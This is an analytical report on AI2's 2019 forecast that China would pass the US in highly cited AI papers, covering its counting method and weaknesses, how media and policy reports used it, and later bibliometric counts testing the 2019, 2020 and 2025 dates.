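# The Allen Institute for AI's 2019 forecast that China would overtake the US in the most-cited AI papers

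## What the 2019 analysis counted and how it projected

In March 2019, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, published *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a forecast by Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of which country would produce the most influential AI papers. They projected that if current trends continued, China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of AI papers in 2019, the most-cited 10% in 2020 and the most-cited 1% by 2025. These dates depend on which papers they counted, how they credited papers to countries and how they extended the trends past the last year of data.

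Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen created AI2. MIT Technology Review's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* describes one of its projects, Semantic Scholar, as a search engine that uses AI to help people find and analyze scientific papers. The forecast came from the Semantic Scholar project but used publication records from Microsoft.

Cady and Etzioni were responding to an AI development plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017 (in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Its drafters ranked China second in the world by number of papers but conceded that the country lacked "major original results" in basic theory and core algorithms. Counting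 papers could not show whether China was overcoming that weakness.

Researchers cite earlier papers that they build on, test or dispute, so analysts treat the number of citations a paper collects as a rough measure of its influence. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an article's impact as how much it changes the direction of research, and uses citations to approximate it.

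By August 2019, Chinese AI papers were cited more on average than AI papers worldwide but less than American ones, according to Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* Cady and Etzioni objected to comparing countries by average citations because the average can rise when a country publishes more middling papers or fewer bad ones. If a country publishes ten papers, one with 50 citations and nine with none, its average is 5. Without five of the uncited papers, its average would be 10, even though it had published no more good papers.

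The Allen Institute ranked the AI papers published each year by citations and looked at who had written the top ones. "Top-10% papers" and "top-1% papers" are the most-cited tenth and hundredth of each year's papers. Ranking within a year prevents older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, from displacing newer ones. The ranking included only AI papers. A 2018 Tsinghua University report had compared AI papers with all of computer science, so citation habits in other branches could affect which AI papers counted as highly cited.

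### The papers and their citations

The data came from the February 21, 2019 version of the Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG), a publication database that Microsoft has since discontinued. Microsoft built it with software that reads scholarly material across the web. According to Wang, Shen and colleagues in *Microsoft Academic Graph*, by November 2019 it held more than 225 million publications and listed each paper's authors in order, with the institutions they declared. This approach suited AI because several of the field's leading outlets, including the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, do not use DOIs, the permanent identifiers on which some other databases depend.

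Cady and Etzioni used the journal and conference papers that MAG tagged "artificial intelligence", over two million in all. The restriction to journals and conferences excluded patents, which Microsoft had started to enter as publications in 2018. It can also exclude preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal publication. Private AI labs often report their latest work in preprints, as CSET noted in a later comparison of the two countries that gave the American company OpenAI as an example. The analysis may therefore have missed some highly cited US papers.

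MAG's tag is also only one way to decide which papers count as AI. Murdick and colleagues used the subject labels that researchers give their own preprints to train a language model to recognize AI papers. Their selection and the papers under MAG's tag overlapped by only 29%.

MAG had two citation counts for each paper. The plain count covered citations that Microsoft's software had found and verified. The estimated count added citations that the software had missed but that probably existed, according to *Microsoft Academic* (2017), a comparison of citation data for 29 journals. Cady and Etzioni used the estimated count. *The coverage of Microsoft Academic* (2017), a study of one university's publications, had used the plain count instead, partly because Microsoft had not fully disclosed how it made its estimates. The choice seems to have made little difference to Cady and Etzioni's results,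 which were very similar with the plain count.

### Which papers counted as American or Chinese

A paper's country depended on its authors' affiliations, the institutions they name on the paper. An affiliation shows where an author works, not their nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford University has an American affiliation. Cady and Etzioni inferred each institution's location from its website and name rather than looking it up.

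An institution counted as American if its website ended in .com or .edu. It counted as Chinese if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its website ended in .cn or .hk.
- Its name included the word "China" or "Chinese".
- Its name included Beijing, Huazhong, Nanjing, Shandong, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Tianjin, Tsinghua, Wuhan, Xidian or Zhejiang.

The Allen Institute counted a paper as American if at least one author had an American affiliation, and as Chinese if at least one author had a Chinese affiliation or if the text was in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China.

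These rules misplace some institutions. Cady and Etzioni pointed out that Alibaba, a Chinese company, counted toward the US because it has a .com website. DeepMind, a London laboratory at deepmind.com, would also count as American. AI2's address, allenai.org, fits neither country's rule, so a paper written entirely by AI2 staff would not count as American. A paper from a US government laboratory with a .gov address would not count as American either. China Medical University in Taiwan would count as Chinese because of its name.

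Microsoft Research Asia, a large laboratory in Beijing, was missing from the list of leading Chinese institutions. Cady and Etzioni suspected a defect in the data. Their own rule could explain the omission, since Microsoft's website ends in .com and the laboratory's name contains none of the listed words.

Cady and Etzioni thought .com affiliations introduced little error, because fewer than 2% of Chinese papers and only 5.2% of US papers had one. The US had 29% of the most-cited 10% of papers in 2018. If 5.2% of those US papers had a .com affiliation and all of them were wrongly counted as American, correcting the mistake would lower the US share by only about 1.5 percentage points. Many of them probably also had an author at a US university and would still count as American. But company papers may be more common among the most-cited papers, and the estimate leaves out .org and .gov institutions.

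A more direct method of locating institutions was available. Microsoft's documentation of MAG lists a column for each institution's identifier in GRID, a register of research organizations. Murdick and colleagues took institutions' locations from GRID and Web of Science, another publication database, and got different country affiliations for 10% of articles.

The analysis used whole counting, in which a paper with authors in both countries counts in full for each. Fractional counting would instead divide the credit, so a paper with three authors at Stanford and one at Tsinghua would add three quarters of a paper to the US total and one quarter to China's, rather than one paper to each. Joint papers made up 5.5% of US papers and 5.6% of Chinese papers in the data.

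Whole counting raises both countries' shares but does not change which one is ahead, because a paper with authors in both countries adds the same amount to each share. Leaving out these joint papers would therefore give the same crossing year, the first publication year in which China's share exceeds the US share. Fractional counting could give a different year if one country regularly supplied most of the authors on joint papers.

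### What the counts showed

China passed the US in number of AI papers in 2006. Chinese output surged from about 2001 to a peak in 2010. It then rose and fell but never dropped below the American total, as GeekWire reported from AI2's charts. The State Council had ranked China only second by number of papers in its 2017 plan, without naming the data it used. World output grew from just under 5,000 AI papers in 1985 to more than 143,000 in 2018.

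The US kept its lead longer among highly cited papers. Its share of top-10% papers fell gradually from a high of 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5%. Cady and Etzioni gave exact shares only for this group. The other shares in the table are estimated from their charts, and the group sizes are calculated from the total of 143,000 papers.

| AI papers published in 2018 | Approximate number | US share | China's share | Forecast date for China to pass the US |
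|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited 50% | 71,500 | about 25% | about 25% | 2019 |
| Most-cited 10% | 14,300 | 29% | 26.5% | 2020 |
| Most-cited 1% | 1,430 | about 36% | about 30% | 2025 |

The American lead widens toward the top of the ranking. Murdick and colleagues also found that Chinese institutions generally had a larger share when the citation threshold was lower.

Cady and Etzioni also looked at best paper awards, whose winners are chosen by committees at the main conferences. The US was still firmly ahead in these awards, although Chinese authors had won at AAAI and ACL in 2012 and at CVPR in 2017. The awards cover far fewer papers than the top 1%, and Cady and Etzioni considered the committees' choices somewhat idiosyncratic.

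### Extending the lines

To project when China would overtake the US, Cady and Etzioni fitted a straight line to each country's share over the last five years of data and extended the lines until they met. The lines met in early 2020 for top-10% papers and in 2025 for top-1% papers. The post has no margin of error for either date.

Dividing the gap between the two countries by the number of points it shrinks each year gives the number of years until they draw level. For example, if the 2018 gap of 2.5 points in the top 10% closed by 1.2 points a year, counting the American decline and the Chinese rise together, it would disappear after 2.1 years, around the start of 2020. At half that pace, it would take 4.2 years, until 2022. Even at the faster pace, the US would still be 0.1 points ahead among the papers of 2020, so the forecast for that year was close to a tie.

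The top-1% date is much more sensitive to how fast the gap closes. The gap of about 6 points has to shrink by nearly 0.9 points a year to disappear by 2025. At half that pace, it would disappear in 2032, a delay of seven years, compared with two years for the top 10%.

The top-1% projection also depends more heavily on the trend continuing, because it uses five years of data to project seven years past the last of them. A line fitted to the surge in China's total output of AI papers that ended in 2010 would have greatly overestimated its later output. The trend in the top 1% also need not match the trend in the top 10%. In data on all the sciences from 2000 to 2010, *The European Union, China, and the United States in the Top-1%* (2014) found that American papers stood out far more in the top 1% than in the top 10%, whereas China's top-1% papers were roughly a proportional subset of its top-10%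 papers. The American lead in the top 1% could therefore shrink more slowly or more quickly than its lead in the top 10%.

### Too early to count

Papers also need years to gather enough citations for their ranks to settle, a delay called citation lag. Etzioni told GeekWire that other researchers need time to read a new paper and then publish work that cites it. By the snapshot of February 21, 2019, a paper from the first days of 2018 had had less than fourteen months to gather citations, and one from the last days of December had had about seven weeks. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, a more recent tracker of top-10% papers, allows a three-year lag before including a publication year.

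MAG found citations to recent articles sooner than Scopus, a commercial database, according to research summarized in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020). MAG also merged preprints with their published versions and kept the citations to both, so a December 2018 conference paper that had circulated online since the spring had more time to collect citations than one that had not.

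Short citation histories also produce ties. If the cutoff for the top tenth is four citations, many papers will have exactly four, and each country's share will depend on which of those papers are included. Murdick and colleagues included all tied papers and noted that AI2 had not explicitly addressed the problem.

The least settled year, 2018, also strongly affected the forecast. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the usual way to draw a line through scattered points, the first and last years affect the slope most. Suppose, again as an illustration, that Cady and Etzioni used such a fit, that their lines passed through the 2018 shares, and that the true gap for that year was one point wider than the early citations suggested. The top-10% date would then move about one year later, to 2021, and the top-1% date about three years later, to 2028.

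An error of that size is also more likely in the top 1%, because the group is so small. If each place in a top group were an independent draw, chance would typically shift the gap between the countries by about 0.6 percentage points among 14,300 papers and about 2 percentage points among 1,430.

Cady and Etzioni argued that because citations lag behind influence, their results might understate the rising impact of Chinese research. This is plausible for China's overall standing in early 2019, when its newest work had not yet gathered its citations, but less convincing for its share of the most-cited papers. American papers from 2018 were just as new, so the lag would lower China's share only if Chinese papers gathered citations more slowly.

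AI2's researchers acknowledged that raw citation counts are a noisy measure. They planned to repeat the study with Semantic Scholar's count of "highly influential" citations, which is meant to separate papers that build on earlier work from those that mention it in passing. They also planned to examine whether researchers prefer to cite authors of their own nationality, which could speed up China's rise in the rankings as its number of researchers grew. Jiangjiang Yang and Etzioni returned to the comparison in an AI2 post in May 2021.

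## How the forecast was reported and used

AI2 published the forecast on March 13, 2019, and news outlets in the United States and Asia covered it within days. Most gave the dates correctly. The errors in the coverage were mainly about what Cady and Etzioni had counted. Some headlines presented a forecast about research papers as a forecast about AI as a whole.

### From AI papers to AI as a whole

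Space Daily (2019) ran the Agence France-Presse story under the headline *China is overtaking US in artificial intelligence*, without the word "research". The trade publication AI Business (2019) went further in *China To Overtake U.S. In AI Within 5 Years*, reporting that China was on track to become the world leader in AI within five years, a goal it had set for 2030. That goal also included an AI industry worth about $150 billion, which a lead in highly cited papers would not provide.

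The five-year figure came from Etzioni, who had told GeekWire that if current trends continued, China would pass the US in the highest-impact papers within five years. He was talking only about papers, and his date was about a year earlier than the post's date of 2025.

The Verge wrote that by some measures China had already reached its 2030 goal, but in AI2's data China was clearly ahead only in the total number of papers. The Verge also took the result as a sign that China's plan for AI, with its generous government investment, was working. The timing makes this doubtful, because China had passed the US in number of papers in 2006 and the State Council issued the plan only in July 2017, less than eighteen months before the data ended. Cady and Etzioni concluded that effective Chinese investment in AI research came more than a decade before the plan, and AFP reported this conclusion correctly.

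MIT Technology Review limited its headline to research but wrote that China might have "the best AI research in just two years". Two years fits the forecast for when China would overtake the US in the most-cited 10% of papers. The most-cited 1% could more reasonably be called the best, and China was forecast to take the lead there in six years. Wired's headline of the same day, as listed in AI2's *News Articles*, was "China is Catching Up to the US in AI Research—Fast". This matched the data, in which the US still led in both groups.

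Nature was more careful in an August 2019 article that Scientific American reprinted. It gave each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers and reported that China could pass the US in that measure in 2020 if the trend continued. It also described parts of AI that paper counts leave out. Zheng Nanning, who directs an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, pointed out that industry and universities worldwide relied on American software to build AI systems, and that American companies made most of the leading AI chips.

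### Mistakes about the count

AFP reported that China had already passed the US in published AI papers, but that many of China's papers "were considered" medium-quality or low-quality. This wording is from the version that the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2019) printed as *Researchers: China is overtaking United States in artificial intelligence*. Cady and Etzioni had used the two terms to make a point about how averages work, not to judge China's papers. They were objecting to average citations while discussing another study, the *AI Index 2018*, which had found that Chinese papers were being cited at an increasing rate.

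TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, wrote that AI2 had examined more than two million papers "originating in China". The papers came from around the world, and Chinese papers alone could not have shown which country was ahead. The mistake may have started with the MIT Technology Review article that TechNode was summarizing, which described AI2 as examining the number and quality of papers coming from China. TechNode also took the result as support for the much broader claim that China was on track to match American expertise in AI by 2020.

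Dai's South China Morning Post article, *China's AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric*, reported that Chinese researchers were "poised to be in" the most-cited 50% of papers that year and the most-cited 10% the next. This sounds as if they had yet to enter either group, but China already had 26.5% of the top-10% papers. The forecast was about when it would have more than the US.

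Dai also described the two countries' shares of top-10% papers as shares of citations, though the two measures can be very different. If each country had 100 papers in the top group, and the American papers averaged 60 citations and the Chinese papers 40, the countries would have equal shares of the papers, but the US would have 60% of their combined citations.

GeekWire described the American share as papers "attributed primarily to U.S. authors", but AI2 counted any paper with at least one author at an American institution. GeekWire also corrected its list of China's leading institutions, which had included Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. On the corrected list, the Chinese Academy of Sciences had the most citations and Tsinghua University came second, ahead of two universities in Hong Kong.

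### The change of title

Cady and Etzioni first called their post *China to Overtake US in AI Research*. GeekWire quoted that title in March 2019, and Changelog, a news site for software developers, used it when linking to the post. The title later became *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, although the post's web address still has the original wording.

AI2 had changed the post's title by November 2019. That month, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) cited the post twice, once under each title. Congress had set up the commission to advise on AI and national security.

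Cady and Etzioni do not explain the change of title in the post. The new title fits their abstract better, because the abstract makes the forecast conditional on current trends. Their conclusion is more confident than the new title, stating that "by most measures" China "is overtaking the US" in high-impact papers, although in their data it was still behind in the top 10% and the top 1%. AI2 returned to the subject in May 2021 under a more cautious title, *China is closing in on the US in AI research*, which CSET cites in its later comparison of the two countries.

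### Etzioni's case for research money and visas

Etzioni, then AI2's chief executive, wanted the result to prompt the US government to act. He told MIT Technology Review that the country urgently needed to increase funding for AI research and commit to visas for AI students and experts.

The forecast came soon after President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019. According to The Verge, the order included no new money for research. The White House's budget proposal, released the same week as the forecast, set aside $208 million for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but MIT Technology Review reported that it would also cut funding for science. Etzioni told GeekWire that the government should put more emphasis on basic research. He said that neither the order nor the budget had specifics, and that the country needed them "even sooner than we had thought".

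Etzioni considered immigration even more important than money. In interviews with GeekWire and The Verge, he accused the administration of discouraging talented foreigners from coming to the US and staying there. He said AI2 had benefited greatly from its international staff. He and Cady wrote in the post that recent US obstacles to foreign students and scholars would probably speed up China's rise.

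Under AI2's counting rule, a Chinese researcher at an American university adds to the American share. If that researcher moves to Beijing and writes an equally successful paper there, the US has one paper fewer than it would have had and China has one more, which changes the gap by two. Many researchers could have made such a move. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported that around 80% of international students who earned computer science doctorates in the US, including those from China, stayed in the country.

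Cady and Etzioni did not measure the effects of visas or funding. The American share of top-10% papers had been falling since 1982, through many changes in both, so the decline is not evidence of what recent policies had done. More research money or easier visas might well have slowed the decline, but their analysis provides no evidence for that.

Etzioni also thought the situation was more pressing than it appeared from the numbers, because citations take time to accumulate. The post said only that the results "may understate" the rising impact of Chinese research, but GeekWire reported him as saying they were likely to understate China's current influence.

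### Kai-Fu Lee's objection

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies who had set up Microsoft's and Google's operations in China, thought the forecast was somewhat exaggerated. "There's definitely momentum," he told MIT Technology Review, "but the time horizon is farther out."

His main reason was that the US still had the vast majority of the world's most influential scientists, as measured by citations to each person's work. He asked whether deep learning, the method behind most of AI's recent progress, would have existed without Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton worked in Canada, so the example is better evidence that a few individuals matter than that the US leads.

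Other evidence from the time fits Lee's view. According to a 2018 Chinese report that Nature cited, China had about 18,200 AI scientists and engineers at the end of 2017, second only to the US, which had roughly 29,000. But China ranked sixth in the number of top AI researchers, identified by h-index (the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each). Zheng thought China might need five to ten years to match the US and the UK in fundamental theories and algorithms.

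However, Lee and AI2 measured different things. A scientist's total citations and h-index build up over a career, so they partly reflect who was doing important work ten or twenty years earlier. AI2 ranked each year's papers separately, which would show a change much sooner. But AI2's method gave every paper in the top 1% the same weight, so a paper that founded a new branch of AI would have counted no more than any of the other 1,400 or so for 2018.

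In the article, Lee did not dispute AI2's figures or offer another date. China could pass the US in top-1% papers by 2025, as Cady and Etzioni projected, and still have fewer of the scientists Lee had in mind.

Etzioni was more impressed by the quality of Chinese research. He told The Verge that the results refuted the stereotype of Chinese AI research as incremental. He accepted that Chinese scientists citing one another might influence the figures, but said that several Chinese papers had won best paper awards. Those awards show that China produced some outstanding work, but not how much of its rise in citations came from within China. The US was also still well ahead in best paper awards.

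Lee also hoped that talk of an "AI race" would not distract people from the progress of science as a whole. Etzioni agreed that open research can benefit everyone, wherever it comes from, but he worried about the economic effects of losing the lead. He asked whether the next Google would "be founded here or in China" if the US fell to second place.

GeekWire cited figures from CB Insights, a market research firm, showing that 48% of the $15.2 billion invested in AI startups worldwide in 2017 went to Chinese startups and 38% to American ones. The US still led in highly cited papers at the time, so while the location of such research may influence where companies start, other factors clearly matter too.

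### Use in policy documents

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence listed the forecast among worrying trends in its interim report, as an example of shrinking American leadership in research. The commissioners quoted the dates when China would overtake the US in the top 10% and top 1% of most-cited papers, but left out the condition that current trends continue. They introduced the dates with "one study found", although both were projections.

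Elsewhere the commission was more careful, warning that the US could lose its place in the coming decade as the main base for AI research, development and application "without a reversal of current trends". In a note on differing views of the competition, it listed the AI2 post alongside Lee's book *AI Superpowers* and called its own judgments preliminary. Its proposed priorities included investing in AI research and recruiting talent, as Etzioni had urged, but the forecast was only one of many sources for them.

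In June 2020, Murdick and colleagues examined the forecast's method as part of their work on definitions of AI. Other writers took the result as given. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021), for example, used the 2025 date as background for a forecasting question that opened in September 2021.

The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* called the forecast an "authoritative assessment". It stated all three predicted dates as fact, but added that China was still behind in breakthrough papers.

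The same phrase and several nearly identical sentences appeared in *The Great Tech Rivalry*, a December 2021 report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021). They wrote that the US "will fall to second" in top-1% papers by 2025 and put the American lead in best paper awards in a footnote. They also named Carissa Schoenick as the post's author, although Cady and Etzioni had only thanked her for comments on a draft.

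"Authoritative" was too strong a word for a blog post that gave no margin of error and whose authors acknowledged counting Alibaba as American. The first two forecast years had also passed by December 2021, but Allison and colleagues did not mention either one, and they cited the 2019 post instead of AI2's May 2021 update. They listed Lee among their key sources on AI but did not mention his objection to the forecast.

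The commission's and the Belfer Center's endorsements were connected through Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who chaired the commission and was an outside reviewer of the Belfer report. The report opened its discussion of AI with his judgment that China was now a "full-spectrum peer competitor".

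## Later counts and whether the three dates held

Most later counts put China ahead of the US in the most-cited 10% of AI papers, with China passing the US as early as 2016. Analysts have counted the top 1% less often, and their results conflict. The counts also differ in their databases, selection of AI papers and rules for crediting joint papers, so a difference of a year or two between them may come from the method alone.

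### A crossing in 2018

In June 2020, Murdick and colleagues estimated that China had overtaken the US in the most-cited 1% of AI papers in 2018, seven years earlier than AI2 had forecast. If they were right, China was already ahead when Cady and Etzioni published their post.

They combined MAG with two commercial databases, Web of Science and Dimensions, and counted English-language articles published from 2010 to 2019. They used the highest citation count for an article when the databases differed. An article counted for China, the US or the European Union only if it had an author there and none in either of the other two.

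Murdick and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the seven-year difference: their selection of AI papers overlapped with AI2's by only 29%, they located institutions differently, and they included all tied papers. They did not estimate how much each reason mattered. Switching between databases moved their own crossing years by one to three years, so the choice of database alone is unlikely to explain all seven.

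The crossing year depends on which papers are counted, because China caught up at different times in different branches of AI. It passed the US in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but the US still led in natural language processing in 2019. A definition of AI that includes more vision papers will therefore tend to give an earlier crossing year. Vision is also the largest of the three branches, with 32% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022, compared with 15% for robotics and 11% for language, according to *The state of global AI research* from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory.

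All these crossing years are based on citations collected over a short period. Murdick and colleagues collected their data between December 2019 and February 2020, when papers from 2018 were one to two years old and most papers from 2019 were less than a year old.

### Parity in the top 5% and a ratio of 0.92

In the title of AI2's May 2021 update, Yang and Etzioni described China as "closing in on" the US, which implies that China was still behind by their measure. In its 2022 brief, *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, CSET counted the 5% of AI papers with the most citations. China published half as many of these as the US in 2010 and about the same number in 2019. Joint US–China papers made up 24% of each country's highly cited papers in 2019, compared with the roughly 5.5% that Cady and Etzioni found among all AI papers. China's highly cited papers received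 35% of their citations from outside China. The US still led at 13 top AI conferences, with 51% of the papers in 2019 to China's 31%.

Parity in the top 5% in 2019 is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lead in the top 1% in 2018. China generally has a larger share at less selective thresholds, so it should have reached parity in the top 5% first. Differences in method probably shifted at least one of the dates.

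In September 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters to predict the ratio of Chinese to American top-1% AI papers for 2021. The question cited AI2's forecast only as background and used different data, drawn from the same three databases that Murdick and colleagues had used, but with whole counting. Together, the 78 forecasters gave a 27% chance to a ratio between 0.8 and 0.9, 22% to one between 0.9 and 1, and 26% to a ratio of 1 or more, which would have meant that China had caught up. The actual ratio was 0.92.

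This is close to the path AI2 projected. In AI2's data for 2018, China had about 30% of top-1% papers and the US about 36%, a ratio of 0.83. If that gap had closed at a steady pace until 2025, the ratio would have been about 0.90 in 2021.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative voided a later version of the question because the dataset was no longer available for 2022 onward. Microsoft had retired MAG, one of the three databases, at the end of 2021. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) describes OpenAlex as MAG's successor, but OpenAlex is a separate database, so nobody can extend AI2's original series to 2025 with data from the same source.

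### Papers shared with Europe

Murdick and colleagues found China ahead in 2018, while the RAND Forecasting Initiative found it behind in 2021, although they used similar data. They also counted papers with both American and Chinese authors differently, but this cannot explain the conflicting results because it does not change which country is ahead. The table illustrates this with invented figures, starting with 100 American and 92 Chinese papers, 24 of which are joint.

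| Counting rule | US papers | Chinese papers | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China papers count for both countries | 100 | 92 | 0.92 |
| US–China papers count for neither | 76 | 68 | 0.89 |
| Papers shared with the EU also count for neither | 56 | 62 | 1.11 |

Leaving out the joint US-China papers removes 24 from each country, so the American lead stays at eight. The last row also leaves out papers with European coauthors, which removes another 20 from the US but only six from China and puts China ahead.

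Murdick and colleagues excluded papers with EU coauthors, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative did not. This difference may explain the conflicting results, though that is only an inference. CSET found that the US had closer ties than China to other leading producers of AI research, so the US probably had more top papers with European coauthors than China did.

Murdick and colleagues thought their rule had little effect, because only 4% of AI articles had affiliations in more than one country. But international papers are much more common among highly cited ones, as the 24% figure for US–China papers shows. China's lead in 2018 may also have been narrow, and the US may have regained first place.

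### The top 10%

China's lead in top-10% papers is better documented. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei worked with the publisher Elsevier, which runs the Scopus database, to find AI papers using about 800 keywords. According to KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*, the US led in 2012 with 629 top-10% papers to China's 425, and China passed it in 2019, a year earlier than AI2 had forecast. Free Malaysia Today (2023) reported under the same headline that China had 7,401 in 2021, 70% more than the US.

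The ratio between the countries is probably more reliable than the totals. Nikkei found about 135,000 AI papers for 2021, so the top tenth would be about 13,500. China's 7,401 would be 55% of those, a far larger share than it has in other whole counts. Elsevier may have ranked the AI papers against a wider group of research, in which case more than a tenth of them could have qualified.

CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* supports a similar ratio with different data. CSET merged six sources, including a Chinese-language one, and used whole counting. In 2021, papers with both US and Chinese authors made up 28% of American top-10% papers and about 17% of Chinese ones. Both percentages count the same joint papers, so China's total must have been about 1.65 times the American total (28 divided by 17).

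However, by CSET's count China overtook the US in 2016, three years earlier than by Nikkei's. In AI2's data, the US was still ahead in 2018. CSET also found that much of China's gain on the US came from papers without foreign coauthors, so joint work with Americans was not the main cause.

ETO at first found the US ahead, with American authors contributing to 36% of top-10% AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and Chinese authors to 31%. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it used whole counting but included only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO also ranked AI articles by publication year, while CSET ranked papers within subject fields. Either difference could have changed the result.

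ETO now puts China ahead, with 59,577 top-10% articles (33%) for 2019 to 2024, compared with 43,026 (24%) for the US. The old and new periods have four years in common, so newer papers alone are unlikely to explain the 12-point fall in the American share. ETO had also improved its data on authors' affiliations, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The American articles in the top 10% still averaged more citations than the Chinese ones, 153 to 115, which suggests that the US does better among the most-cited articles.

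In OpenAlex, with whole counting, Poleg also found China ahead among top-10% AI articles. That series ends with papers from 2022.

China leads with fractional counting too, at least in some branches of AI. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tracks top-10% papers in individual technologies, using Web of Science data and dividing the credit for each paper among its authors (ASPI, 2024). In the 2026 update, which covers papers from 2021 to 2025, China had more than three times as many top-10% papers in machine learning as any other country. It had also overtaken the US in natural language processing, where the US had led narrowly for papers from 2020 to 2024.

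These results for single branches depend heavily on the data. When CSET applied similar methods to its own collection for 2018 to 2022, the US led in both machine learning and language processing. For the same years, ASPI had found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in language processing. Web of Science may also miss a lot of AI research. It contained only 48% of the AI articles that Murdick and colleagues identified for 2010 to 2019, while MAG contained 90%.

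### The 100 most-cited papers

The US still led among the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year, using OpenAlex and whole counting.

| Publication year | Papers with US authors | Papers with Chinese authors |
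|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, so the 100 most-cited are about 0.04% of the year's output, while the top 1% would contain about 2,580 papers. If each place on the list were an independent draw, the gap between the countries would typically vary by eight or nine papers by chance, which is more than the American lead of five.

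The 2024 result also depends on how Hong Kong is counted. Stanford HAI lists it separately, with 15 papers, whereas Cady and Etzioni counted institutions with .hk websites as Chinese. If at least six of those papers had no author in mainland China, China would have been ahead in 2024 under their rule.

The trend in this small group suggests that China may already lead in the top 1%. China's total in the group rose from about half the US total in 2021 to nearly nine tenths in 2024. If the ratio of China's total to the US total in the top 1%, which was 0.92 in 2021, rose by even a quarter as much, China would have been ahead by 2024. But this estimate combines two databases, and the 2024 list may change as papers collect more citations.

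In July 2026, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, published its annual comparison of countries in AI. Li Xiuquan, who directs one of the institute's research centers, said that China still had fewer highly cited papers from top AI conferences than the US (Liu, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, "Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026 released"). Stanford HAI's *AI Report* (2021) had also found that American conference papers were more numerous and more heavily cited than China's, although China had passed the US in its share of citations to AI journal papers in 2020.

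### The three dates

None of these analysts counted the most-cited 50% of papers, so the evidence for the 2019 date is indirect. China already published more AI papers than the US, and both CSET and Nikkei found that it led in the top 10% by 2019, so it probably led in the top 50% too. However, Hung, using OpenAlex and fractional counting, found only a narrow Chinese lead in total AI papers in 2020, 20.6% to 18.5%. Because China's lead was so small, the US could have stayed ahead in the most-cited half a little longer.

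It is too early to test the 2025 date. As of December 2026, papers from January 2025 have had less than two years to gather citations, and those from December 2025 less than one. Poleg's three-year wait would postpone a full ranking of 2025 papers until the end of 2028. The official American figures for all of science and engineering, in NCSES's *S&E publications in the top 1% most-cited journal articles* (2026), also stop at 2022.

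Hung nevertheless ranks papers from 2025, giving China about 48% of "high-impact" AI publications and the US 13% to 14%. Hung calls the 2025 data provisional because OpenAlex may be slow to add papers from late in the year. The reported average of about 38 citations for Chinese papers from 2025 is also implausibly high for papers that were at most about a year old. These figures are weak evidence that China took the lead on schedule.

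| AI2's forecast | Later evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited 50% in 2019 | No direct count. China led in total papers, and in the top 10% by 2019 according to CSET and Nikkei. | Probably correct, or too late |
| Most-cited 10% in 2020 | CSET: crossing in 2016 (six merged sources, whole counting). Nikkei: crossing in 2019 (Elsevier data). ETO: China ahead for 2019–2024 combined (English-language articles, whole counting), after an earlier ETO count had the US ahead for 2017–2022. | China leads; crossing year disputed |
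| Most-cited 1% in 2025 | Murdick and colleagues: crossing in 2018 (three merged databases, papers shared among the US, China and the EU excluded). RAND Forecasting Initiative: ratio of 0.92 in 2021 (same three databases, whole counting). | Undecided; papers from 2025 are too recent |

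## What a share of highly cited papers can and cannot show

In most recent counts, China has more AI papers than the US among the 10% most cited. Part of that lead comes from how much China publishes, and part may come from Chinese researchers citing one another, neither of which would make the papers better.

### Quantity and success rate

A country's share of top papers is its share of all papers multiplied by its relative success rate. For top-10% papers, the relative success rate is the percentage of the country's own papers that reach the top tenth, divided by 10%. Suppose country A publishes 30% of all AI papers, and 8% of its papers reach the top tenth. It then has 24% of the top-10% papers (30% × 0.8). If country B publishes 15% of all papers, and 14% of its papers reach the top tenth, it has 21% (15% × 1.4). Country A has the larger share, although a paper from country B is much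 more likely to reach the top tenth.

Three datasets allow this comparison for China and the US. Stanford HAI gives each country's share of AI papers and of citations for 2024. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) ranks 5.4 million AI papers from MAG by their citations in the first two years, and credits each paper to the country where its last author worked. Hung uses fractional counting to compare shares of all AI papers and of high-impact ones.

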